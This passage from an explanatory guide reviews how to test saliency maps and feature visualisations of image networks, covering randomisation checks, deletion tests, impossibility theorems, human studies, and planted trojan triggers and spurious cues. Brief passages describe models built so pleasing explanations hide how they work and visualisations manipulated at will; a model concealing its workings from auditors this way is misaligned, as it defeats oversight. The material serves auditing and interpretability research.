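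In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can do no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps did differ, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit, which someone could mistake for a sensible explanation.

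Adebayo and colleagues compared some of these maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model, and found the two strikingly similar. They also showed how this can happen in a network with a single layer of random filters. Neighbouring pixels in a plain area switch on the same units, so they have the same gradient, while pixels at an edge switch on a different set. A map of such a network therefore shows the edges of the object, and a viewer who expects the network to respond to the object may accept the map as an explanation.

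If a method fails the test, that is a good reason not to use it to find faults in a model. Passing shows only that its maps depend on the model's weights. A method that used the weights to generate random speckle would also pass, although its maps would explain nothing.

One objection to the test is that its results depend on the images used, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* showed in 2021. The paper's experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Both methods passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other. The results probably depend on the images because a random network and a trained one may both highlight the object when there is only one. Practitioners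 should therefore try a method on images with several objects before rejecting it.

The other objection is that the result can depend on the measure of similarity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image network, and the maps from before and after randomisation scored as more similar under ordinary correlation than under rank correlation. Adebayo and colleagues' own result for integrated gradients also changed with the measure, so it is safer to choose the measure before running the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both versions of the test from classifiers to networks that locate objects in an image.

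### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The next check is whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. In the common version that Elisha and colleagues describe, the practitioner ranks the pixels by their score in the map and blacks out the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%. The network classifies the damaged image at each step. The area under the resulting probability curve summarises the test, and a smaller area means the probability fell sooner.

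The result needs to be compared with the effect of deleting random pixels. If deleting the top 10% of pixels lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.9 to 0.3, but deleting a random 10% lowers it only to 0.8, the map has highlighted pixels that matter to the prediction. If both deletions lower it to 0.3, the network is probably just sensitive to damage. The random pixels should be in clumps about the same size as the highlighted areas, because scattered black dots damage an image differently from a single black patch.

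Sundararajan and colleagues object that deletion produces unnatural images. The score may fall because the network was not trained on anything like them, rather than because evidence for the class has been removed. One response is to repeat the test with other replacements. Elisha and colleagues tried blurring and random noise as well as black pixels, and found the same trends. This makes it less likely that a comparison between methods depends on the choice of black, but all the replacements could still be unnatural in ways that affect the network. The test can also be circular, because a map made by covering patches in black has an advantage when the test deletes pixels by turning them black.

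A contrastive map needs a different deletion test, because the usual one tracks the probability of only one class. A map that highlights general dog features could score well on the usual test, since deleting them lowers the probability of "husky", without showing anything that separates a husky from a shih-tzu. Elisha and colleagues instead delete the highlighted areas and track the gap between the two classes' probabilities. If the map highlights the features that separate the two breeds, the gap should shrink or reverse.

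Even a clear pass shows only that the highlighted areas matter together, not why they matter.

### Comparing the map with known locations

If experts have marked the object or disease, the practitioner can measure how well the map overlaps with the marked area. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, call this plausibility and distinguish it from fidelity. At the US Food and Drug Administration, they tested two methods related to Grad-CAM on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a single lesion in a known position. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network to see how much each contributes, matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the network's activations.

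The best-known test of this kind on real medical images is a chest X-ray benchmark by Saporta and colleagues (2022), which compared seven widely used saliency methods with human experts. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how well people do. Saporta and colleagues measured how much each map overlapped the outlines and whether its highest-scoring pixel fell inside them. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid. Harvard Medical School's account, *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, concludes that the maps need further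 refinement.

The benchmark is strong evidence against using these maps to show a doctor exactly where a disease is, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the network. The radiologists outlined each condition, whereas the network decided whether it was present and may have used evidence outside the outline. For instance, a network could recognise a collapsed lung from the drain that a doctor had already inserted to treat it. A faithful map would then highlight the drain and score badly. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point with a photograph of a butterfly, where their map also marked the leaf the butterfly was sitting on.

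Other comparisons use different references and give more favourable results. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, recorded where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another. But radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule out disease, so a match with their gaze does not show that the map has found the disease. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) compared Grad-CAM with maps for a newer kind of network, using images of collapsed lungs. Its 160 maps included 10 random ones as a control, a good precaution in any such comparison.

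A good overlap shows that the map is plausible, but a poor one means that either the map or the network is at fault. To find out which, you need a network whose evidence you already know, such as one with a deliberately planted fault.

### Comparing several methods

The last check is to compute maps with several methods and see where they differ. Differences don't always mean that a method is wrong. Suppose that a bank lends up to the lower of two limits, one based on income and the other on collateral. For an applicant whose limits are 1 and 3 (in units of 100,000 euros), the output is min(1, 3) = 1. With a baseline of zero for both limits, four methods give these attributions:

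| Method | Income | Collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removing one at a time | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows fit the question "What should the applicant increase?", since more collateral would not help her. The last row fits the question "What can she not do without?", because losing either input would reduce the loan to zero. SHAP divides the credit between inputs when the output needs both. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to compare integrated gradients with the method behind SHAP, and admit that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

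Some disagreements do point to a defect. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give identical outputs for every input, and found that two other methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, each gave the two networks different attributions. Attributions from these methods can therefore depend on how a network is built as well as on what it does.

Agreement between methods can also be weak evidence. Galinkin describes a proof that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and a variant of LIME give the same explanation on average when they use the same kind of noise. Their agreement therefore confirms little, even though they look independent because LIME queries the model while SmoothGrad uses derivatives. Agreement is more informative between methods with different weaknesses, such as Grad-CAM and a masking method.

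An auditor should be especially careful with saliency maps from a company that has an interest in the result. Galinkin cites research in which changes to an image too small for people to see altered its saliency map arbitrarily. Other researchers built models whose pleasing explanations concealed how the models worked. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing the images and computing the maps independently.

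### What attributions cannot tell a user

A method can pass every check so far and still not answer the user's question, such as whether a higher income would improve a credit score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer such questions for networks of ordinary complexity.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also requires the baseline to include values of the feature outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which a black image or a set of training cases normally does. Finally, the model must come from a class flexible enough to behave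 in any given way near the input and follow a different pattern, made of straight pieces, elsewhere. Most neural networks meet this last condition.

A single-feature example shows why the problem arises. Let x be the amount someone has borrowed in the past, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. One model gives a credit score of x/2. Another gives a score of x up to 1.5 and 3 − x after that, because it rewards a credit history but penalises heavy borrowing. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But borrowing a little more would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second. The user wants to know the effect of that small change, while the attribution measures the total change in score from the baseline.

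The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user applies some rule to the attributions to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Let p be the rule's chance of being right for the rising model that it handles worst, and q its chance for the falling model that it handles worst. Then

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule based on these attributions is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model is sensitive at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not increase the output, and a feature with an attribution of zero may still affect the output.

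The theorem concerns the worst case, and a network trained on real data might be easier to read. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attributions could predict how the output changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but none of the methods did on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, which makes them less relevant to how people use saliency maps. People usually look at whole regions, and a map could mark the right region even if its individual pixels were unreliable.

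Saliency maps still have several narrower uses. For a linear model, most methods correctly identify each feature's effect. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change would affect the output. Integrated gradients still give a valid account of how the output differs from the baseline's, if the reader wants that comparison and knows the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM is not complete, but this is no evidence that it would do better.

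For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, as a lender would to check a surrogate's reasons. A hospital, for example, can remove the watermark from several X-rays and see whether the predictions change, which requires no attribution. If there are too many possibilities to test them all, the practitioner can use a saliency map to choose which to test.

Correlated features cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once, because equally good models can rank them differently. Averaging the attributions over many models makes them more stable, but the result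 no longer completely ranks the features within each correlated group. The average also describes a collection of models, so it is of limited use for explaining one model's decision.

### Training a network to give steadier maps

When Lago and colleagues varied the radiation dose or the rotation of their synthetic mammograms, the model's accuracy stayed stable, but the heat maps changed noticeably. A radiologist who saw different maps for two nearly identical scans would have little reason to trust either.

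Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, try to fix this by changing how the network learns. They show that for a network with one layer, f(x) = H(w · x), the gradient map changes between an image x and a slightly altered image x′ by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

H″ is the curvature of the network's response and ‖w‖ is the size of its weights, so a network with a smoother response has steadier maps. Adversarial training is meant to produce this smoothness. An algorithm slightly alters each training image to make the network misclassify it, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. A second version of the method also blurs the activations in an early layer.

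The table compares both versions with ordinary training on three sets of images. Instability here measures how much the plain gradient map changes relative to small changes in the network's outputs, so lower is better.

| Images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, adversarial and blurred | Instability, ordinary | Instability, adversarial | Instability, adversarial and blurred |
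|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (larger photographs) | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, adversarial training made the maps steadier. It also concentrated the attributions on fewer pixels, but it made the maps less stable relative to the network's outputs. Blurring restored some of that stability, although the ordinary network's maps were still the most stable by this measure on all three datasets. In a study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred version as more sufficient and trustworthy.

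On ImageNette, errors rose from 37 per thousand images with ordinary training to 334 with adversarial training and blurring. Bhusal and colleagues measured the quality of the maps only on images that all three networks classified correctly, which leaves out the mistakes that most need explaining. A hospital could hardly justify nine times as many errors to get steadier maps. It also could not keep using its accurate network and take the maps from the retrained one, because those maps would explain a different model's decisions.

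## Visualising what a unit responds to

A saliency map concerns one photograph, so a developer who wants to know what part of a network detects in general can use activation maximisation, the procedure behind feature visualisation. The pictures it produces can suggest what a unit detects. But in most experiments, people predicted a unit's responses better from real photographs that activate it strongly than from these pictures, so a developer should look at both.

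### Building the picture

The developer first chooses whether to activate a single neuron at one position, a whole channel averaged over all positions, or the score of a class. For a class, *Feature Visualization* reports better pictures from the logit than from the probability. This may be because the optimiser can raise the probability by making the other classes less likely, without adding evidence for the chosen one.

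The aim, in the form used by *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), is to find the image

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the activation of the unit, R(x) is a penalty for unrealistic images and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The software then works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Shift, resize and rotate the image slightly, by random amounts.
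3. Run the network on the image and compute how a small change in each pixel would affect a(x) − λR(x).
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that increases this quantity.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Each picture in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps. At every step, the software moved the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels.

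### What the constraints add to the picture

Without a penalty or random shifts, the procedure usually produces noise and fine repetitive patterns. These activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs, and they seem closely related to the tiny alterations that can make a network misclassify an image. Developers therefore have to constrain the optimiser, and every constraint changes the picture in ways unrelated to the unit.

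| Constraint | How it works | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising fine detail | Blurs the image or penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Makes it smoother, but also weakens genuine edges |
| Random shifts, resizing and rotation | Favours patterns that still activate the unit after a small change | Removes details that depend on an exact position, even if the unit uses them |
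| Optimising waves instead of pixels | Describes the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves and rescales them | Reduces fine noise and borrows typical colour combinations from the training images |
| Diversity term | Rewards several pictures of one unit for differing from one another | Can add unrelated details, such as eyes |
| Generative model | Allows only images that a separate image generator can produce | Adds realistic objects and backgrounds that may come from the generator |

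The MACO method takes the third approach further. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at those of a typical photograph and lets the optimiser change only the positions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) justifies working with waves on the grounds that no known penalty matches the structure of natural images, so penalties are only proxies for realism. The natural balance of coarse and fine detail in MACO's pictures comes from the method rather than the network.

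*Feature Visualization* places these methods on a scale according to how strongly they constrain the image. Weak constraints leave patterns that never occur in real use. Stronger ones make the picture more realistic, but they can bring back misleading correlations, such as grass around an animal when the unit responds only to the animal. At the far end of the scale, the method is to search a dataset for photographs that activate the unit instead of synthesising an image.

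### An input that never occurs

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a unit's activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂. An optimiser could increase the activation without limit by making the numbers larger, so it has to keep the input at length 1, meaning that x₁² + x₂² = 1.

The derivative is (3, 4) everywhere. If the optimiser starts at (1, 0), the activation is 3. Adding 0.1 times the derivative gives (1.3, 0.4), which the optimiser shrinks to length 1. The input is then about (0.96, 0.29), and the activation is 4.04. Further steps lead to (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. No other input of length 1 scores as high, because this one points in the same direction as the weights.

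Suppose that real inputs lie only along (1, 0), so x₂ is always zero and the unit never exceeds 3. The visualisation shows an input that never occurs, and the larger of its two numbers is x₂. Someone who saw only this picture would conclude that the unit mainly detects the second feature, although on real inputs it responds only to the first. The real input that activates the unit most, (1, 0), would have led them to the right conclusion.

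A penalty can make the picture more like real inputs. Maximising 3x₁ + 4x₂ − λ|x₂| gives about (0.83, 0.55) when λ = 2 and (1, 0) when λ = 4. But a viewer cannot tell how much of (0.83, 0.55) comes from the unit's weights and how much from the penalty.

Unlike real examples, though, the unpenalised picture shows that the unit would respond strongly if the second feature appeared. This could matter if the inputs change after the network goes into use.

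### Predicting activations from pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether visualisations help people predict which photographs will activate a unit. The units were channels of Inception V1, the convolutional network used in *Feature Visualization*. In each trial, participants had to tell a photograph that activated the channel strongly from one that activated it weakly. For reference, they had nine images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These were either synthetic images or photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test image networks.

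| Experiment | Synthetic references | Natural references |
|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | 82 ± 4% correct | 92 ± 2% correct |
| Second, 23 participants, same references | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, one strongly activating reference | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The ranges are two standard errors on either side. Guessing would give 50%, and participants without any references were close to that, so the synthetic images helped. Natural images helped more, and in the first experiment participants who answered correctly were also 3.7 seconds faster with them. People familiar with convolutional networks did not do significantly better than lay people. Using channels chosen because their visualisations looked easy to interpret did not help significantly either.

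One objection is that natural references have an unfair advantage, because the test photographs are natural too. Borowski and colleagues answer that people want explanations of what networks do with natural inputs. This is a good answer for a developer who wants to know how a unit behaves in ordinary use, but a weaker one for someone worried about unusual inputs, which the experiment did not cover.

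### Telling causes from correlates

This experiment could not test one argument that supporters make for visualisation. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include dogs' faces, so they may not show which of the two a unit detects. An optimised image does not need to include the whole face if the eye is enough to activate the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a square. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are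 visible.

Crowd workers were right 67 ± 4% of the time with synthetic images and 60 ± 3% without any references. But they also reached 66% to 67% with natural photographs, with a mixture of natural and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred outside the most important patch. The two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. A rule that ignores the references and picks the copy whose main object is still visible was right 63% of the time.

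The experiment therefore gave no sign that synthetic images isolate causes better or worse than natural ones, and a mixture of the two did no better than either alone. The squares were all 90 pixels wide, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. A finer test might show a difference between the methods.

### Larger and newer networks

These results came from one fairly old network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on nine networks, covering 767 units and collecting more than 130,000 responses. The networks had up to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images. With natural images, people were right about 80% of the time, and these images helped more than visualisations for every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training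 sets made the units easier to understand.

Adversarial training significantly improved the visualisations of one network, though photographs remained much more helpful. Visualisations of other networks may have been weak partly because of the settings used to generate them. Researchers had tuned most of these settings on Inception V1, and in the 2023 experiment they could adjust only the most important ones for each network.

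Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test on two networks, replacing the most strongly activating test photographs with ones at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell close to chance with visualisations and also fell sharply with natural references. People who learn from extreme examples apparently learn little about a unit's more moderate responses, which are much more common.

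Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the test. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, because they could rule out the wrong answer by its resemblance to the weakly activating references. Subtracting these baselines from the 2023 scores reversed the ranking of the two networks.

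This flaw casts doubt on comparisons between networks more than on the advantage of natural images. In Borowski and colleagues' single-reference trials, participants saw no weakly activating images, so they could not rule anything out in this way. They still did better with natural references, by 73% to 64%.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks in which participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active or described the feature in words. The features came from six vision transformers, a newer kind of image network that divides a photograph into patches and relates them to one another. Because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate each network's activity into simpler features.

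On the clicking task, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled ones. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, so a developer who finds a visualisation clear should still test the interpretation. Participants always saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps together, so it's unclear how much the synthetic image contributed to the scores.

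### Whether networks process the pictures like photographs

A visualisation can activate the right unit while producing unusual activations in earlier layers. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked for this in Inception V1. They visualised units in the last layer because each stands for a known class, such as "cat". They then fed the visualisations into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those produced by photographs of the same class.

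The similarity was scaled so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0. The visualisations scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a cat visualisation was about as dissimilar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza is. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a useful picture of a cat need not have the colours and textures of a photograph. The mismatch is more serious in the middle layers, where *Feature Visualization* found units that respond to parts of objects. If the network recognises real cats through units for paws and ears, a picture that activates the cat unit without activating those units does not explain how the network recognises cats. But the check covered only one network, one visualisation method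 and the units in the last layer. A unit in an early layer has fewer layers before it in which the network can process the picture and a photograph differently.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on real photographs.

### When a visualisation can be relied on

Geirhos and colleagues then proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the most extreme inputs. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for an image x. Suppose the user has perfect visualisations, meaning the images that produce the highest and lowest possible activations, f_max and f_min. The user knows both values and wants to predict f(x) for a new image.

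A user who always guesses halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem states that no rule for reading the pictures has a better guarantee, because for any rule there is a unit with exactly the same visualisations on which the rule is wrong by at least this much for some image. A second theorem shows that the user cannot even be sure of telling whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

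Two simple units show how this happens. Let each input be a pair of brightness values between 0 and 1, and let the activations be

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂

g(x) = 6x₁ + x₂

Both units have their highest activation, 7, at (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical and a user could not use them to tell the units apart. But for the input (1, 0), f gives 3, which is closer to the minimum, while g gives 6, which is closer to the maximum.

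The theorems hold for neural networks in general, including trained ones, and for much simpler functions, such as those that only ever rise as an input rises. Visualisation is fully reliable only in trivial cases, such as a linear function of a single number. It can also show which extreme is closer if the user knows that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next. In the earlier example, where inputs had length 1, a user could recover the weights (3, 4) by multiplying the best input, (0.6, 0.8), by its activation, 5, but only if they already knew that the unit was linear.

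Like the theorem on feature attribution, this result concerns the worst case. The participants who reached 82% with synthetic images clearly learned something about real units. But the result means that a developer cannot assume the same success on a new network and has to test for it.

### Using visualisations to form hypotheses

*Feature Visualization* describes the method as one building block to combine with others and says it will never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. The method is mainly useful for suggesting what a unit might detect, as with the dog-fur unit. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using it to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and pairing it with dataset images.

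The confirming step should use images that could prove the hypothesis wrong. If a picture suggests that a unit detects stripes, the developer can measure the unit's activation on zebras, striped shirts and zebras with the stripes blurred out. A unit that responds to the blurred zebras but not the shirts probably detects something else about the animal.

Developers can also use optimisation to answer questions that they could not answer with a fixed set of photographs, such as what single image would activate two units together, or how an image would have to change for a second unit to respond as well. Optimising for combinations of units is useful because some single units respond to strange mixtures, such as a channel in *Feature Visualization* that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

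Dataset images can also be hard to interpret, because the dataset may contain no photograph that isolates the feature, and it can be unclear which part of a photograph the unit responds to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that features in the early layers of transformers are often active in only one or a few patches of an image, so the whole photograph reveals little. It instead showed the patches that activated each feature most strongly. This makes natural images more informative, which raises the standard for synthetic pictures.

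### More natural pictures

Much recent work tries to make the pictures more realistic and to extend the technique beyond convolutional networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no generally accepted way to visualise units in vision transformers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) proposes a single procedure for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, including units in their intermediate layers.

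*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the goal of the optimisation. The method makes the activations in several layers follow the same distribution as those produced by real reference images, rather than making one activation as high as possible. If a real dog activates an eye detector at two positions, a picture covered in eyes no longer scores well. For a unit inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate it most. The method also gives more weight to activity that contributes to the unit, so grass that merely appears behind many birds has less influence on the picture generated for a beak detector.

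Görgün and colleagues tested whether the pictures were recognisable by using a separate network, CLIP, to classify them. The table gives the share CLIP assigned to the intended class.

| Visualised network | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 69.1% | 66.6% | 12.9% |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 64.8% | 68.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-32 (transformer) | 65.8% | 56.0% | 17.5% |

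In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of the VITAL pictures were also closer to the correct class than their descriptions of pictures from other methods.

These results show that the pictures are much easier to recognise, but not that they are more faithful. When VITAL visualises a class, its reference images are ordinary photographs of that class, so its picture of a husky may look like a husky partly because the photographs do. On one transformer, CLIP recognised the VITAL pictures more often than real photographs, which suggests that its score is higher for typical-looking images. VITAL would probably also do well on the layer-by-layer check, but that would be weak evidence, because it optimises for matching activations in earlier layers. A stronger test would be whether people predict a unit's responses better from VITAL pictures than from the reference images.

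Other methods use diffusion models, which generate realistic images from text. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts the text prompt until the generated image strongly activates the chosen units. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that using a prompt loses information, especially for units inside the network, whose features may have no name, and proposes EnergyDPS to avoid this loss. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside the diffusion models themselves. Its optimisation starts from an image already steered towards the feature, so some of what the final image shows may come from that starting image.

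Görgün and colleagues warn that a generative model can add artefacts that make the picture less faithful to the network under study. A developer can check for this by editing the picture. If an image of a dog on a beach strongly activates a unit, the developer can replace the beach with a plain background and measure the activation again. If the activation hardly changes, the beach probably came from the generator.

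## Comparing the methods at finding known faults

When a saliency map highlights a watermark on an X-ray, the network may be relying on the watermark, or the map may be wrong about what the network uses. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by planting a fault in a model and testing whether a method helps people find it. Because they know what the fault is, they can count how often the method reveals it and how often it raises a false alarm on copies of the model without the fault.

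A trojan is a common planted fault in image networks. It makes the network give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain feature, called the trigger. For example, a network might label any photograph with a fork in it as a cicada.

Finding a trojan is probably easier than most real debugging. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations. Testers also usually reveal which output is faulty, whereas a developer whose model has a thousand classes may not know whether there is a fault at all. A method that finds planted faults may therefore miss real ones. Failure to find planted faults counts against a method but isn't conclusive, because a few planted faults cover only some of the ways a model can go wrong.

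### Images that contain the trigger

Casper and colleagues tested a network with 12 planted faults that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. There were four faults of each type:

| Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch on the photograph | A smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole photograph | An elephant-skin texture makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
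| An object in the scene | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Some triggers worked only on one class of photograph. A green star, for instance, turned a wallet into an orangutan.

They gave 16 attribution methods an easy version of the task, using 100 photographs that already contained one of the patches. They scored each method by how well its maps correlated with the true position of the patch. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Most methods struggled to beat it. The plain gradient, LIME and three others did slightly better on average, but only occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time, beat it consistently.

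The test suited occlusion because each patch took up about 8% of the photograph, and covering it removed the whole trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features. They didn't test attribution methods on styles or objects. Correlation is a strict measure, since a map that marked only the outline of the smiley would score poorly even though a person could recognise the smiley from it.

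A more basic problem is that a saliency map can only highlight what is in the image. A developer who already has photographs of wallets with green stars can see that the network classifies them as orangutans, and may not need a map to work out why.

### Triggers that nobody has photographed

Synthesis methods build pictures that produce the faulty output, so they don't need an image of the trigger. Casper and colleagues compared nine of these methods, including two they had developed themselves. Four of the nine were versions of feature visualisation, and most of the others made patches that cause the network to give the wrong answer when pasted onto a photograph.

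The survey had 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each fault, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best single method averaged 49%. The combined pictures did best overall, but the margin could be due to chance. None of the methods revealed the four style triggers, which lowered every average. If people were only guessing on those four, then with the best single method they were right about two thirds of the time on the other eight.

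Casper and colleagues found that pictures of the output unit for the faulty class helped more than pictures of the ten inner units that most raised that class's score when amplified. They suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several units together, and that pictures of single units add distracting features.

The results also depended on how the optimiser represented the image. Feature visualisations that built the image from waves failed for both inner and output units. Visualising the output unit with an image generated by a small network was among the most successful methods. So a developer who finds nothing with one version of feature visualisation should try another.

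Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods "do more with less" than attribution methods. Synthesis methods do need less, since they work without images of the trigger. But the researchers scored attribution methods by correlation and synthesis methods by people's answers, so the results don't show how much better synthesis is.

One part of a follow-up contest asked for open guesses instead of multiple-choice answers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on five attempts to identify four secret object triggers. A team using feature visualisation correctly identified the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but guessed a Christmas tree when the answer was a potted plant. The team also found that the ordinary features of a class tend to obscure the trigger, so a picture for "lawn mower" may mostly show parts of lawn mowers.

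Two entries found all four triggers. One generated patches, while the other ranked words by how strongly the faulty class responded to the concepts they named. Both compared the faulty network with a healthy one. A developer who has adapted a downloaded network can compare it with the original, but someone who buys a finished network usually has nothing to compare it with.

### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Models often learn spurious cues by accident, unlike trojans.

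Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on images of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. It was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, so it had clearly learned to use them. They compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked all of the background and none of the animal. On a scale where identical images score 1, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

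The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared each mislabelled image's map with the map of the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The two maps looked much the same, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99.

They also asked 54 people to act as testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers' median willingness to recommend a model with a spurious background was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

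In these tests the cue was visible and filled the background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined harder cases, including networks that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. In the faulty networks, a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background indicated one age group.

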